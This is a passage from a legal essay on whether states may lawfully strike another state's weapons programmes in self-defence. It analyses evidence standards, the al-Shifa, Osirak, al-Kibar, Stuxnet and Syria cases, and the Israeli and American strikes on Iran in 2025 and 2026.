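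That requirement is hard to apply to a programme that the neighbour can rebuild. Bombs can destroy fermentation tanks, but the scientists will still know how to grow anthrax and can buy new tanks. If the raid would delay the programme by only a year, the government may be tempted to target universities, power stations and the scientists themselves, or to overthrow the neighbour's leaders. But it has a right only to stop a particular attack, not to make every future attack impossible. If the neighbour rebuilds, the government would have to show again that an attack was imminent and that peaceful means would fail, so a plan to bomb the site every few years is hard to justify as self-defence.

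A raid can also be too small to be necessary to the state's defence. If the neighbour has already moved its filled bombs elsewhere, destroying the plant will not stop the attack.

The raid might also release what it is meant to destroy. Anthrax escaped from the Soviet plant at Sverdlovsk without any explosion. In March 1991, American soldiers blew up Iraqi rockets at Khamisiyah without knowing that they contained the nerve agent sarin. The Pentagon later estimated that about 100,000 troops might have been exposed to low levels of it. Anthrax rarely passes from one person to another, but a raid on a plant that held smallpox virus could start an epidemic in countries that had no part in the dispute. An attack on a working nuclear reactor could spread radioactive material across borders.

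The government has to count these deaths among the consequences of its raid. The more dangerous it says the plant's contents are, the more it must explain how it will keep them from escaping. It might use very hot fires to kill the spores. It might instead strike before the plant has produced any, but that is when its legal case is weakest.

### Who has to prove what

The *Oil Platforms* judgment put the burden of proof on the state that had used force. The United States said that Iran had fired the missile that hit the *Sea Isle City*, while Iran suggested that Iraq had done it. The American claim of self-defence would fail if the evidence was too weak to show that Iran was responsible, so the court did not have to decide which state had fired the missile.

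The International Court of Justice found the satellite pictures of the alleged launch sites too unclear. A Kuwaiti officer said he had seen the missile fly overhead, but he made his statement ten years later, and the Arabic version left out the missile's direction. Shipping and defence publications had blamed Iran, but the court did not know what their reports were based on, and it repeated its earlier warning that many reports may come from one source.

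The evidence about the warship was better. Mine-clearing crews had found mines nearby with serial numbers that matched other Iranian mines, including some from an Iranian vessel that American forces had boarded. The court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", since both Iran and Iraq were laying mines at the time. It held that neither American action was lawful self-defence. Iran still lost its claim for compensation under a treaty protecting trade between Iran and the United States, because the attacks had not interrupted any such trade.

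The court never said how strong the evidence had to be. Rosalyn Higgins, who had voted for the outcome, criticised her colleagues for this omission in *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins*. International courts have several standards to choose from. The "balance of probabilities" standard requires only that a fact be more likely than not. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission required the more demanding "clear and convincing" evidence, and O'Connell would require the same of a state that strikes before an attack reaches it. In 2007 the International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence in a genocide case.

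No treaty specifies the standard of proof for self-defence. Governments have sometimes claimed to meet a high one, as when the United States told the Security Council in October 2001 that it had "clear and compelling information" about al-Qaeda's role in the attacks of 11 September. "Clear and convincing" evidence seems the better standard, though it is not settled law, because a mistaken raid kills people and may start a war, and the government that orders it usually relies on intelligence that outsiders cannot test. The drawback is that a state facing a hidden weapons programme would find this standard harder to meet than a lower one, since the suspect controls most of the evidence.

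Wilmshurst accepts that governments cannot publish some intelligence without exposing its source. She says they should publish as much as they reasonably can, and that the burden on them grows as their action becomes more far-reaching and irreversible. For the anthrax plant, the government would need evidence that the neighbour means to attack, that the attack is near, and that it threatens the government's own country, as well as evidence of what is in the tanks.

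### The strike on al-Shifa

On 7 August 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania and killed 224 people. Thirteen days later, American cruise missiles hit training camps in Afghanistan and the al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum, Sudan. The missiles destroyed the plant and killed a night watchman.

In a letter to the Security Council, the United States said that it had acted in self-defence under Article 51. It said that Osama bin Laden's organisation used the targets, that the plant was producing chemical weapons, and that repeated efforts to persuade Sudan to stop supporting the group had failed. The letter did not mention any request to inspect the plant. As Kajtár notes, the United States did not plead a state of necessity.

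The main evidence was a soil sample that an agent working for the CIA had collected near the plant months earlier. A laboratory found that the sample contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. American officials said that EMPTA had no commercial use, that the plant was closely guarded and did not seem to make medicines, and that bin Laden had a financial interest in it.

Much of this was soon discredited. The plant made a large share of Sudan's medicines and had a UN-approved contract to supply veterinary drugs to Iraq. Foreign visitors and engineers who knew the site described an ordinary factory. When American officials chose the target, they did not know that Salah Idris, a Saudi-based businessman, had bought it in March 1998. Officials at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons said that EMPTA could have legitimate uses. Idris's lawyers hired Thomas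 Tullius, a chemist at Boston University, who tested samples from the ruins and found no trace of EMPTA.

The US Treasury had frozen about $24 million of Idris's money. He sued, and in May 1999 the government released the funds rather than defend its decision in court. Sudan asked the Security Council to send a fact-finding mission, but the United States opposed this and the Council sent nobody. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry into the attacks of 2001, reported that President Bill Clinton and his senior advisers still stood by their judgement, and that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment.

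None of this proves that the sample was false. But even a genuine sample would show only that the chemical had been in the ground near the plant. It could not show who had made it, or whether al-Qaeda would receive any. In *Oil Platforms*, the International Court of Justice did not accept matching serial numbers on mines as conclusive evidence, so a single soil sample could hardly be conclusive.

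*Self-Defense or Self-Denial* criticises the American claim on other grounds, arguing that lightly armed terrorists more than seven thousand miles away could not make self-defence necessary. That gives too little weight to the embassy bombings. The United States had just suffered a serious attack and had reason to expect another, so its claim of necessity was much stronger than that of the government in the anthrax example. Its case failed because it did not show that the attackers were linked to the plant.

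The strike also shows why lawyers count economic consequences. Werner Daum, a former German ambassador to Sudan, later guessed that the loss of medicines had caused several tens of thousands of deaths. Nobody has measured the number, which may be far smaller, but the raid probably caused other deaths besides the watchman's.

### Small chances and large losses

A small chance of an enormous loss can make a strike seem like the cautious choice. Sandy Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, told the 9/11 Commission that he had considered what would happen if the United States spared al-Shifa and someone released nerve gas in the New York subway two weeks later.

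Suppose, with invented numbers, that the anthrax plant has a 2 per cent chance of leading to an attack that kills a million people. A raid would cut that chance only to 1 per cent, because the neighbour might rebuild. The raid would certainly kill 200 people, with a 5 per cent chance of releasing spores that kill 10,000 and a 1 per cent chance of starting a war that kills 300,000. The expected deaths from the raid are therefore 200 + 500 + 3,000, or 3,700. Inspections, if the neighbour allowed them, would cut the chance of an attack to 1.2 per cent and kill nobody.

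| Choice | Expected deaths from an anthrax attack | Expected deaths from the raid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Bomb the plant | 10,000 | 3,700 | 13,700 |
| Inspect the plant | 12,000 | 0 | 12,000 |

Inspections are the best choice here, and the raid is not necessary as long as they are available. If the neighbour refuses them, bombing leads to 6,300 fewer expected deaths than doing nothing. A minister who looked only at the totals would then order the raid.

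Using force would still be illegal even if the government could prove beyond any doubt that the risk was 2 per cent, because that would not prove that an attack was coming.

The totals also depend heavily on the chance of an attack, which nobody can measure. If it is 0.5 per cent instead of 2 per cent, doing nothing leads to 5,000 expected deaths and bombing leads to 6,200. The raid reduces expected deaths only if the chance of an attack is above about 0.74 per cent. No intelligence service can reliably tell a risk of 0.5 per cent from one of 2 per cent, and a government that already wants to strike has a strong incentive to believe the higher figure.

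## Strikes on weapons programmes from 1962 to 2018 and how states reacted

The government that fears the anthrax plant might argue that other states' attacks on weapons programmes have changed the law. Testing that argument requires knowing, for each strike, what right the attacker claimed and how other governments responded.

### The Cuban quarantine

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed launch sites that the Soviet Union was building in Cuba for nuclear missiles able to reach Washington. No treaty forbade the missiles, and Cuba had agreed to take them. President John F. Kennedy's military chiefs wanted to bomb the sites, but Kennedy chose a naval "quarantine" to stop ships carrying offensive weapons to the island. His government avoided the word "blockade" because it implied a state of war, but it still threatened force against foreign ships on the high seas.

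The United States avoided relying on Article 51 and went instead to the Organization of American States, the regional body for the Americas, which on 23 October recommended that its members take measures against the missiles, including armed force. Chapter VIII of the UN Charter lets regional bodies deal with threats to peace, but Article 53 forbids them to take "enforcement action" without the Security Council's authorisation, which the Soviet Union would have vetoed. Leonard Meeker, the State Department's deputy legal adviser, argued that the quarantine was not enforcement action because the organisation had only recommended it and no member had to take part. This argument is weak because it would let a regional body bypass the Council whenever it recommended force instead of ordering it.

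Abram Chayes, Meeker's superior, later explained why the lawyers had left out self-defence. He accepted that "armed attack" might cover some action before an attack began. But he thought that stretching the term to cover a threatening deployment, when no attack was imminent, would have trivialised the effort to justify the action legally. A broad claim of self-defence would also have suited the Soviet Union, which was within range of American missiles in Turkey.

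In the Security Council, Britain, France, Chile and Venezuela supported the United States, while the Soviet Union and Romania condemned it. Ghana applied Webster's test from the *Caroline* correspondence and found no instant and overwhelming necessity. The Council never voted on the rival draft resolutions. On 28 October the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles.

The Cuban missiles were much closer to use than an unfinished plant, and the evidence for them was unusually good. American lawyers still would not call the quarantine self-defence, which counts against a right of preventive force, but only weakly, because they also had a diplomatic reason to prefer a justification that neighbouring states had endorsed.

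### Israel's argument for bombing Osirak

On 7 June 1981, fourteen Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that France was supplying. The attack took two minutes and killed four people, one of them a French technician. Ruys (2018), in *Israel's Airstrike Against Iraq's Osiraq Nuclear Reactor*, describes it as the first deliberate destruction of a nuclear reactor and the first time a country had openly attacked another's nuclear facilities.

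Israel claimed self-defence. On 12 June its ambassador, Yehuda Blum, made the case to the UN Security Council (1981). He began with Iraq's hostility. Iraq had refused to sign an armistice after the 1948 war, still considered itself at war, and in February 1980 had published a charter that called Israel a "deformed entity" and committed Iraq to all-out war against it.

Blum said Iraq had insisted on reactor fuel enriched to 93 per cent, which is weapons grade, and had turned down a lower grade in 1979. Iraq had received 12 kilograms of this uranium and was expecting 24 more, which Blum said would together be enough for a bomb. The reactor could also produce enough plutonium for about one bomb a year. He estimated that Iraq could have a nuclear weapons capability by the mid-1980s. Israel had pressed the supplier governments to stop, without success.

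Osirak was due to start up within weeks, and Blum's last point was that bombing it after that would have spread lethal fallout over Baghdad. Israel had left two smaller Iraqi reactors alone because they were already running.

Israel was running out of time to bomb the reactor safely, which explains why it struck in June but does not show that an Iraqi attack was near. Israel itself estimated that Iraq was years from having a weapon, and Iraq had made no decision to use one. The strike would also have failed Schmitt's last-window test of 2003, which requires the enemy to have committed itself irrevocably to attack.

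Blum also quoted the British jurist Humphrey Waldock, who had written that it would be "a travesty" to make a state wait for the first and perhaps fatal blow. But Waldock was writing about a state already facing an "assailant". His passage supports anticipatory self-defence, but it does not clearly justify attacking a reactor that was not yet operating.

Israel's evidence was also disputed. Sigvard Eklund, head of the IAEA, told the Council that his inspectors had found no diversion of nuclear material from peaceful uses. They had last visited in January and were due back in June. He thought diversion of the fuel would have been easy to detect, whereas Israel said a determined government could exploit gaps in the inspections. France insisted that the reactor was for research. According to Ruys, Israel had also taken a threatening remark by Saddam Hussein out of context.

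American officials asked Israel for specific intelligence and received only vague worst-case scenarios, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021), which draws on declassified documents. The officials found no evidence of the "secret bunker" Israel said lay beneath the reactor. The IAEA said it already knew of a vault there, and that nobody could use it to produce plutonium.

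### Why states condemned the raid

More than fifty speakers took part in the UN Security Council debate, and every one except Israel's condemned the raid, though not all for the same reason.

Mexico and China said that self-defence requires an armed attack and that none had occurred. Mexico added that the Charter had abolished preventive war because such wars let powerful states decide for themselves what threatened them. Britain, Sierra Leone, Niger and Oman objected that no attack was imminent, which suggests they would have accepted self-defence against an imminent attack. Britain said "there was no instant or overwhelming necessity for self-defence". The UN Security Council's records show that one delegate, whose country had diplomatic relations with both sides, was troubled that Israel was claiming a right to do the same again.

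The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, gave the narrowest reason, telling the Council that Israel had violated the Charter because it had "failed to exhaust peaceful means". On that reasoning, a state that had exhausted those means might lawfully bomb an unfinished reactor.

Just Security quotes a much broader objection from the United States, which cited the lack of any evidence that Iraq had launched or was planning an attack. It held that a state's "military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" was not in itself a sufficient basis for defensive force. If that is the law, the failure of diplomacy makes no difference, because the right of self-defence never arises, and the same would apply to the anthrax plant.

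Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) relies on this statement to argue that the United States has never adopted a theory of preventive self-defence. The claim fairly describes the justifications the United States has given for particular wars, including Iraq in 2003, but it is harder to reconcile with the 2002 National Security Strategy.

On 19 June, the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 487 (1981)* by fifteen votes to none. The resolution condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter, called on Israel to refrain from any such attacks or threats, and considered Iraq entitled to "appropriate redress". It also called on Israel, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to open its own nuclear facilities to IAEA inspection.

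The Council imposed no sanctions, and the operative paragraphs do not use the word "aggression". Uganda and Tunisia said they had wanted more. The United States had worked with Iraq on the text and had suspended some arms deliveries to Israel, but it opposed going further.

The General Assembly was harsher in November. It condemned Israeli "aggression" and called on states to stop supplying Israel with arms, by 109 votes to 2 with 34 abstentions. Only Israel and the United States voted against, and the United States had already agreed in the Council that the raid was illegal. The states that abstained did not necessarily accept Israel's legal claim either. The members of the European Community, for example, had jointly refused to read Article 51 as allowing a strike on another state's alleged nuclear weapons programme, citing the "obvious dangers".

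Ruys shows that states from every region rejected the legal theory of preventive force when they condemned the strike on Osirak. Sweden, for instance, warned that the theory would extend self-defence "almost limitlessly" to future dangers that each state defined for itself. Many speeches also stressed Iraq's good record, since it was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had accepted inspections. A defender of preventive force could therefore argue that the condemnation might not protect a state that hides its work, but the objections to the theory itself did not depend on Iraq's record.

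Most scholars agreed that the raid was illegal, including some who sympathised with Israel. Nydell, whose work Ruys reviews, thought Israel had credible grounds for believing Iraq wanted the bomb and little hope of stopping it peacefully. He still concluded that Israel had acted to keep Iraq from becoming more powerful, not to stop an imminent attack. Kaplan was one of the few who supported the self-defence claim, arguing that a nuclear attack could have ended Israel's existence.

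In *Israel's Air Strike Upon the Iraqi Nuclear Reactor*, D'Amato argued instead that the raid fell outside Article 2(4) because Israel wanted only to destroy a reactor, not to take Iraq's territory or compromise its independence. The 1986 Nicaragua judgment made that kind of argument hard to sustain.

### Whether the raid slowed Iraq's programme

Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Ephraim Kam, an Israeli strategic analyst, thought it probably would have had one if Osirak had survived, according to a BBC report quoted by Israel National News.

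Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that Israel's 1981 raid on the Osiraq reactor succeeded, drawing partly on evidence from Iraqi scientists. He argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for a weapon, and that Iraq's foreign suppliers would probably have cut it off if it had tried. He also thinks the raid may have made Saddam Hussein more determined to build a bomb. During the 1980s Iraq switched to a much larger, secret programme to enrich uranium, and inspectors worked out its extent only after the 1991 war.

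The dispute can't be fully settled, because we can't know what Iraq would have done if it had kept its reactor. Reiter's account fits the later record better, since the programme that worried inspectors in 1991 did not depend on Osirak. Kam could reply that, without the strike, Iraq would have pursued both the reactor route and the later programme at once.

The dispute matters legally because defensive force must be capable of stopping the attack. A state cannot easily call a raid necessary if it expects the raid to push a hostile programme underground and speed it up. Israel's ministers could not have known in June 1981 what Iraq would do next, so Iraq's later conduct alone does not show that they acted unlawfully. A government planning such a raid today has less excuse for ignoring the risk.

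### Al-Kibar and the meaning of silence

Commentators call Israel's policy of denying nuclear weapons to hostile neighbours the Begin Doctrine, after Menachem Begin, the prime minister who ordered the Osirak raid. The Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025) lists Israel's 2007 raid on Syria as the doctrine's next application. On 6 September that year, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near al-Kibar, in the eastern desert. The CIA later identified it as a nearly complete reactor, probably built with North Korean help to produce plutonium.

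Deeks quotes the analysts Leonard Spector and Avner Cohen on the "near total lack of international comment or criticism" that followed the raid. North Korea condemned it. Syria complained that Israel had violated its airspace but denied that it had lost a reactor. The Security Council did nothing.

A state's silence counts as acceptance of a practice only if the state could have reacted, had reason to, and still failed to do so over time. The International Law Commission's commentary on this rule adds that a state can hardly accept a practice it does not know about, and that its silence is stronger evidence of acceptance when the practice affects its interests.

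Other governments knew within days that Israel had bombed something in Syria, but they had no official account of the target for more than seven months, until the CIA briefed Congress and the press in April 2008 and released a twelve-minute video. The IAEA found uranium particles at the site and concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared. By then, any state that protested would have been defending a secret reactor long after it was destroyed.

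Israel also made no legal claim that other states could accept or reject. It did not officially admit the raid until March 2018, and it did not send the Security Council a letter under Article 51. A government that stayed silent might have thought the raid was lawful self-defence, but it might equally have thought the raid illegal though useful, or have disliked Syria too much to defend it. Silence therefore cannot show *opinio juris* in this case.

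A better argument for giving the silence some weight is that the ban on aggression protects all states, so every government arguably had an interest in objecting. Many of the same governments had objected loudly in 1981. Deeks thinks the differences between the two reactors do not fully explain the change in reaction, and suggests that states may have become more tolerant of force when an unpredictable government is acquiring weapons of mass destruction.

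If silence counted as acceptance, a small state would have to protest against every illegal act by a stronger one or risk losing the rule that prohibits it. Customary international law avoids this problem because it depends on a pattern over time, and the raid on al-Kibar was a single incident.

### Stuxnet and the threshold for cyber force

The United States and Israel allegedly created Stuxnet, malicious software that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in about 2009 and 2010. The software changed the speed of the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, while showing the operators normal readings. It probably wrecked about a thousand centrifuges and is not known to have hurt anybody.

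No treaty specifies when a cyber operation becomes a use of force. The usual test comes from the *Tallinn Manual* of 2013, which Schmitt and other experts wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia. Under this test, a cyber operation is a use of force if its "scale and effects" are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. The phrase comes from the Nicaragua judgment.

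The experts suggested several factors for borderline cases. The most important is severity, meaning how much physical harm the operation does. Others include how quickly and directly the harm follows, how far the operation intrudes into protected systems, and whether it has a military character. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, said similarly in 2012 that operations causing death, injury or significant destruction would probably be uses of force.

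Suppose the government in the anthrax example hacks its neighbour's plant instead of bombing it. If the software makes the fermentation tanks burst, the operation is a use of force, just as a commando raid with explosives would be. Copying the plant's files is espionage, which is not a use of force. Wiping the files is harder to classify, because it breaks no equipment but may set the programme back as far as a bomb would. France said in 2019 that it did not rule out treating some operations without physical effects as force, but states have not agreed on this.

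Stuxnet broke machinery, and the *Tallinn Manual* experts all considered it a use of force but disagreed about whether it was also an armed attack. If it was, Iran might have had a right of self-defence while the sabotage lasted, but could not have exercised it before discovering the cause.

Neither state alleged to have carried out the operation has admitted it, let alone argued that it was lawful. Iran acknowledged some damage and blamed its enemies, but it did not ask the Security Council to treat the sabotage as an armed attack. A secret operation contributes very little to custom, because other states cannot judge conduct they do not know about or a justification that nobody has given. Those responsible may have kept it secret because they doubted that it was legal, although they also had obvious military reasons.

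### The strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018

The states that attacked Syria in April 2017 and April 2018 were responding to chemical weapons that had already been used. On 4 April 2017 sarin killed more than eighty people in the rebel-held town of Khan Shaykhun. Three days later the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the Shayrat airbase, from which it said the attack had come. Investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) later held the Syrian government responsible for the sarin.

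President Donald Trump said that preventing and deterring the spread and use of chemical weapons was a vital American security interest. His government did not develop this policy reason into a theory of international law. It could not easily have claimed self-defence, since Syria had attacked neither the United States nor an ally that had asked for help. Punishing Syria to deter it from using chemical weapons again looks like an armed reprisal, which the General Assembly declared unlawful in 1970. Russia, Iran and Bolivia condemned the strike, but many American allies welcomed it or said they understood it.

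A year later, on 7 April 2018, chlorine killed dozens of people in Douma, near Damascus. On 14 April the United States, Britain and France fired about a hundred missiles at a research centre in Damascus and two storage sites near Homs. Britain published a statement of its legal position the same day. It claimed a right of humanitarian intervention, a doctrine under which a state may use force without the Security Council's permission to relieve extreme suffering, and it set out three conditions:

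- There must be convincing evidence, which the international community generally accepts, of extreme and large-scale distress that needs urgent relief.
- It must be objectively clear that no practicable alternative to force would save lives.
- The force must be necessary and proportionate to relieving the suffering, and strictly limited to that aim.

Britain said the strikes met all three conditions. Its claim on the first was open to dispute, because Russia and Syria denied that a chemical attack had taken place and OPCW inspectors had not yet reached the site. The larger problem is that few other states accept the doctrine, and the Non-Aligned Movement has repeatedly rejected it. France stressed Syria's breaches of Resolution 2118 and the Chemical Weapons Convention, but a breach of either does not permit individual states to use force. The United States again offered no comparable legal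 theory. The US Justice Department published an opinion on the strikes, but it dealt with the president's powers under the American constitution.

Russia asked the Security Council to condemn the strikes as aggression. Only China and Bolivia joined it in voting for the draft resolution. Eight members voted against, and Ethiopia, Equatorial Guinea, Kazakhstan and Peru abstained. The vote shows that most members would not support Russia's draft, which condemned the strikes but not Syria's chemical attacks. It does not show that they thought the strikes were lawful. A failed resolution does not change the law, and three of the eight votes against came from the states that had carried out the strikes.

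Whether saving civilians can make an illegal strike morally defensible is separate from the legal question. Even the British doctrine would not give the government that fears the anthrax plant a legal basis for striking it, because the doctrine applies only when people are already suffering, and the neighbour has not used its weapon on anyone.

### Whether the record changed the law

| Case | Right claimed | Objections | Silence or support |
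|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | Action under a regional organisation | Soviet Union, Romania, Ghana and others | American allies gave support; the Council did not vote |
| Osirak, 1981 | Self-defence against a future nuclear attack | Every other state that spoke | No state endorsed the claim in the debates |
| Al-Kibar, 2007 | None | Syria and North Korea | Nearly every state was silent |
| Stuxnet, about 2009–10 | None | Iran | Nearly every state was silent |
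| Syria, 2017 | No developed legal theory | Russia, Iran, Bolivia and Syria | Many American allies gave political support |
| Syria, 2018 | Humanitarian intervention, by Britain | Russia, China, Bolivia and others | Eight Council members voted against condemnation; four abstained |

Israel in 1981 was the only state in these six cases to claim a right to destroy a weapons programme in self-defence before an attack was imminent. The United States justified its 1998 strike on al-Shifa as self-defence after the embassy bombings. In its 2002 National Security Strategy, it asserted in general terms a right similar to the one Israel had claimed, but the governments that invaded Iraq the following year based their formal case on Security Council resolutions.

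The strongest evidence of change is that protests weakened. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, did not respond to its strike on Syria's al-Kibar reactor in 2007, and refused to condemn strikes on Syrian chemical weapons sites in 2018. Taken alone, these reactions might suggest that states now accept force against such programmes.

But the reactions concern different acts. States were silent about the bombing of one reactor that its owner denied having, and they declined to condemn strikes on a government that they believed had just gassed civilians. A lawyer who wanted to derive a single new rule from these cases would have to supply the justification that the attackers left out. The cases show only that governments are less willing to protest when the target is unpopular, the evidence looks good and the strike kills few people. This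 pattern helps a government predict how others will react to a raid, but it is poor evidence of what states believe the law allows.

Ruys notes that even William Taft, the State Department's legal adviser, accepted in a 2003 defence of the invasion of Iraq that the mere possibility of a country one day becoming able and willing to attack gives no state the right to strike it first. The ban on aggression is also a peremptory norm, and states' silence about al-Kibar and Stuxnet falls far short of the acceptance needed for such a right to override it.

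## The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel and the United States attacked Iran openly in 2025 and 2026 and told the Security Council that they were defending themselves and each other. Other governments therefore had legal claims to judge, which they did not have after Israel's raid on al-Kibar.

### Two wars in nine months

Iran had no nuclear weapon in June 2025 and denied that it wanted one. But it had enriched about 440 kilograms of uranium to 60 per cent, far above the level that power stations use and close to weapons grade. On 12 June the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations by failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities. The board said the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material to weapons.

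Israel attacked the next morning. It bombed the enrichment plant at Natanz, missile sites and air defences, and killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel. On 22 June American aircraft bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. A ceasefire stopped the fighting on 24 June.

On 28 February 2026, during new nuclear negotiations, the United States and Israel attacked Iran together. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated against Israel, American forces and several states that had not joined the attack, including Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil passes. By the end of March nearly 2,000 people had died across the region, according to *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*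 (D'Alessandra, 2026). Iran's Foreign Ministry complained that one strike landed 350 metres from the working reactor at Bushehr.

In June the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum to end the war. Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The two countries soon exchanged fire again, then made a further agreement to stop, according to RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*.

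The United States and Iran had still not settled the dispute in early December. Ravid (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 4 December that no direct talks were planned, mainly because Iran wanted the United States to lift sanctions and end its naval blockade first. President Trump had said he would not decide what to do next before the new year. Two days later Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said Iran would not abandon negotiations, according to Vedomosti's *Аракчи* (2026).

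The General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes the blockade of another state's ports or coasts. The United States therefore needs a legal justification for its current blockade as well as for the February attack.

### Imminence without a weapon

Israel told the Security Council that its attack of June 2025 was a last resort against an imminent threat, and that it had reached its last window of opportunity. If "imminent" means that an attack is about to happen, the claim fails, because Iran had no nuclear weapon to attack with. Schmitt accepted this, and in an article for the Lieber Institute three days after the attack he asked instead whether Israel could meet his own last-window test, which depends on the enemy's intent, its capability and the defender's remaining opportunities.

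Schmitt relied on decades of threats as evidence of Iran's intent. Khamenei had said only a month earlier that Israel was a "cancerous tumor" and would be eradicated. Some lawyers read such speeches as domestic politics. Schmitt thought that the side making the threats should bear the risk of being misunderstood, and that a state deserves more leeway when a wrong guess could destroy it.

Iran's capability was harder to show. Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, had said in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Khamenei had not authorised one. She also said, however, that its uranium stockpile was unprecedented for a state without such weapons. Schmitt argued that Iran could assemble a bomb quickly and secretly, then put it underground where nobody could destroy it, so he thought it reasonable to count a capability that Iran would probably acquire soon.

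The evidence was mixed on whether this was Israel's last window of opportunity to act. Trump had given Iran sixty days to make a deal, and Israel struck on the sixty-first. But American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet on 15 June, and the matter was about to go before the Security Council because of the IAEA board's finding. Schmitt concluded that lawyers could reasonably argue either side. He thought that deciding for Israel would require reading all three conditions somewhat generously, and that the nuclear danger was a reason to do so.

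This goes well beyond his 2003 version of the test, which required an irrevocable commitment to attack. In June 2025 Iran's leaders would still have had to decide to build a bomb, finish it, and decide to use it against a country that most experts believe has nuclear weapons. Even if each step was probable, all three together may have been unlikely. If past threats can count as a decision to attack, and a probable future weapon as an actual one, the test permits much of what the American strategy of 2002 permitted.

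Nicholas Tsagourias, a law professor at the University of Sheffield, was more confident that Israel had acted lawfully. In *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* (Articles of War, 2025), he relied on the Chatham House and Bethlehem factors, including the scale of a nuclear attack and past attacks on Israel by Iran and the armed groups it supports. He also quoted the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, who had said in April that Iran was "not far" from a weapon, perhaps months away. Tsagourias argued that a right of self-defence would be worthless if it began only after a nuclear strike.

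The record of past attacks does distinguish Iran from the neighbour with the anthrax plant. But other factors on Tsagourias's list count against his argument. One is whether a state has the weapon or only its components, and Grossi had said in the same interview that Iran did not have a nuclear weapon. Grossi was also estimating how far Iran was from having a weapon, not how far it was from using one. Rejecting Israel's claim does not mean that a state must absorb a nuclear strike before it may act. Under the older test, Israel could still have attacked once Iran was preparing to launch, although it might then have had very little time.

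Geoffrey Corn, formerly the US Army's senior expert on the law of war, and Orde Kittrie, a former State Department nuclear lawyer, also defended Israel. In *Israel's attack on Iran's nuclear weapons program is fully justified*, published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, they called June 2025 the last feasible opportunity to stop Iran getting the bomb. The IAEA board had described efforts to change Iran's course as "at an impasse", and Iran had responded by speeding up its nuclear work. Corn and Kittrie put Iran's "breakout time" at a week, but that is only the time a country needs to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. It doesn't cover building the bomb or deciding to use it.

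The argument from imminence was weaker by February 2026. The Israeli law professors Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, whom D’Alessandra quotes, had considered the imminence of the nuclear threat important in assessing the 2025 attack. They now thought the threat was less imminent because the bombing had set the programme back. Trump had also warned that Iranian missiles could soon reach the United States, but Gabbard told Congress in March that Iran could begin to develop such missiles before 2035 if it decided to try.

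Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force lawyer, argues in *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) that the threat was nevertheless imminent. Thirteen years earlier he had written that the evidence did not justify a strike on Iran, but he says that both the facts and the meaning of imminence have since changed. Inspectors no longer knew for certain where the enriched uranium was. Iran's air defences were weak after the 2025 war, but it was trying to buy new ones from China. He also quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who said that within a year or eighteen months Iran would have so many missiles and drones that nobody could act against it.

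Dunlap is right that good intelligence and open skies can make an attack more precise, which may save civilians. These conditions made February a convenient time to attack Iran, but they are not evidence that Iran was going to attack anyone. Rubio forecast that Iran would become harder to bomb, and using force to keep a rival from becoming stronger is preventive.

### A war already under way

Corn and Kittrie mainly argue that Israel did not need to show imminence because it was already at war with Iran. They date the war from April 2024, when Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel. Iran fired over 180 more missiles that October. In their view, a state in an armed conflict may strike the enemy's most dangerous weapons when doing so is most militarily advantageous, even if the enemy's next attack is not imminent.

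The United States adopted this theory for the war of 2026. Reed Rubinstein, the US State Department's legal adviser, set it out on 21 April in the department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He wrote that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence" for this war.

Rubinstein began with a long list of attacks. Between 2021 and 2024, for example, Iran's Revolutionary Guards and the militias they support attacked American personnel and facilities in Iraq and Syria more than a hundred times. He argued that these attacks, and those on Israel, had started an armed conflict that the ceasefire of June 2025 only paused. He said that a conflict ends when the fighting has stopped with some stability and permanence, and that Iran, Israel and the United States had all kept planning for more fighting. He concluded that the United States did not have to show again that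 its force was necessary and proportionate, or that an attack was imminent.

Suppose the government that fears the anthrax plant had exchanged missiles with its neighbour last year, before a ceasefire. Under Rubinstein's theory, it could bomb the plant now without showing that an anthrax attack was coming or that inspections would fail. The neighbour could use the same theory to bomb the government's airfields if it also claimed to have been the original victim.

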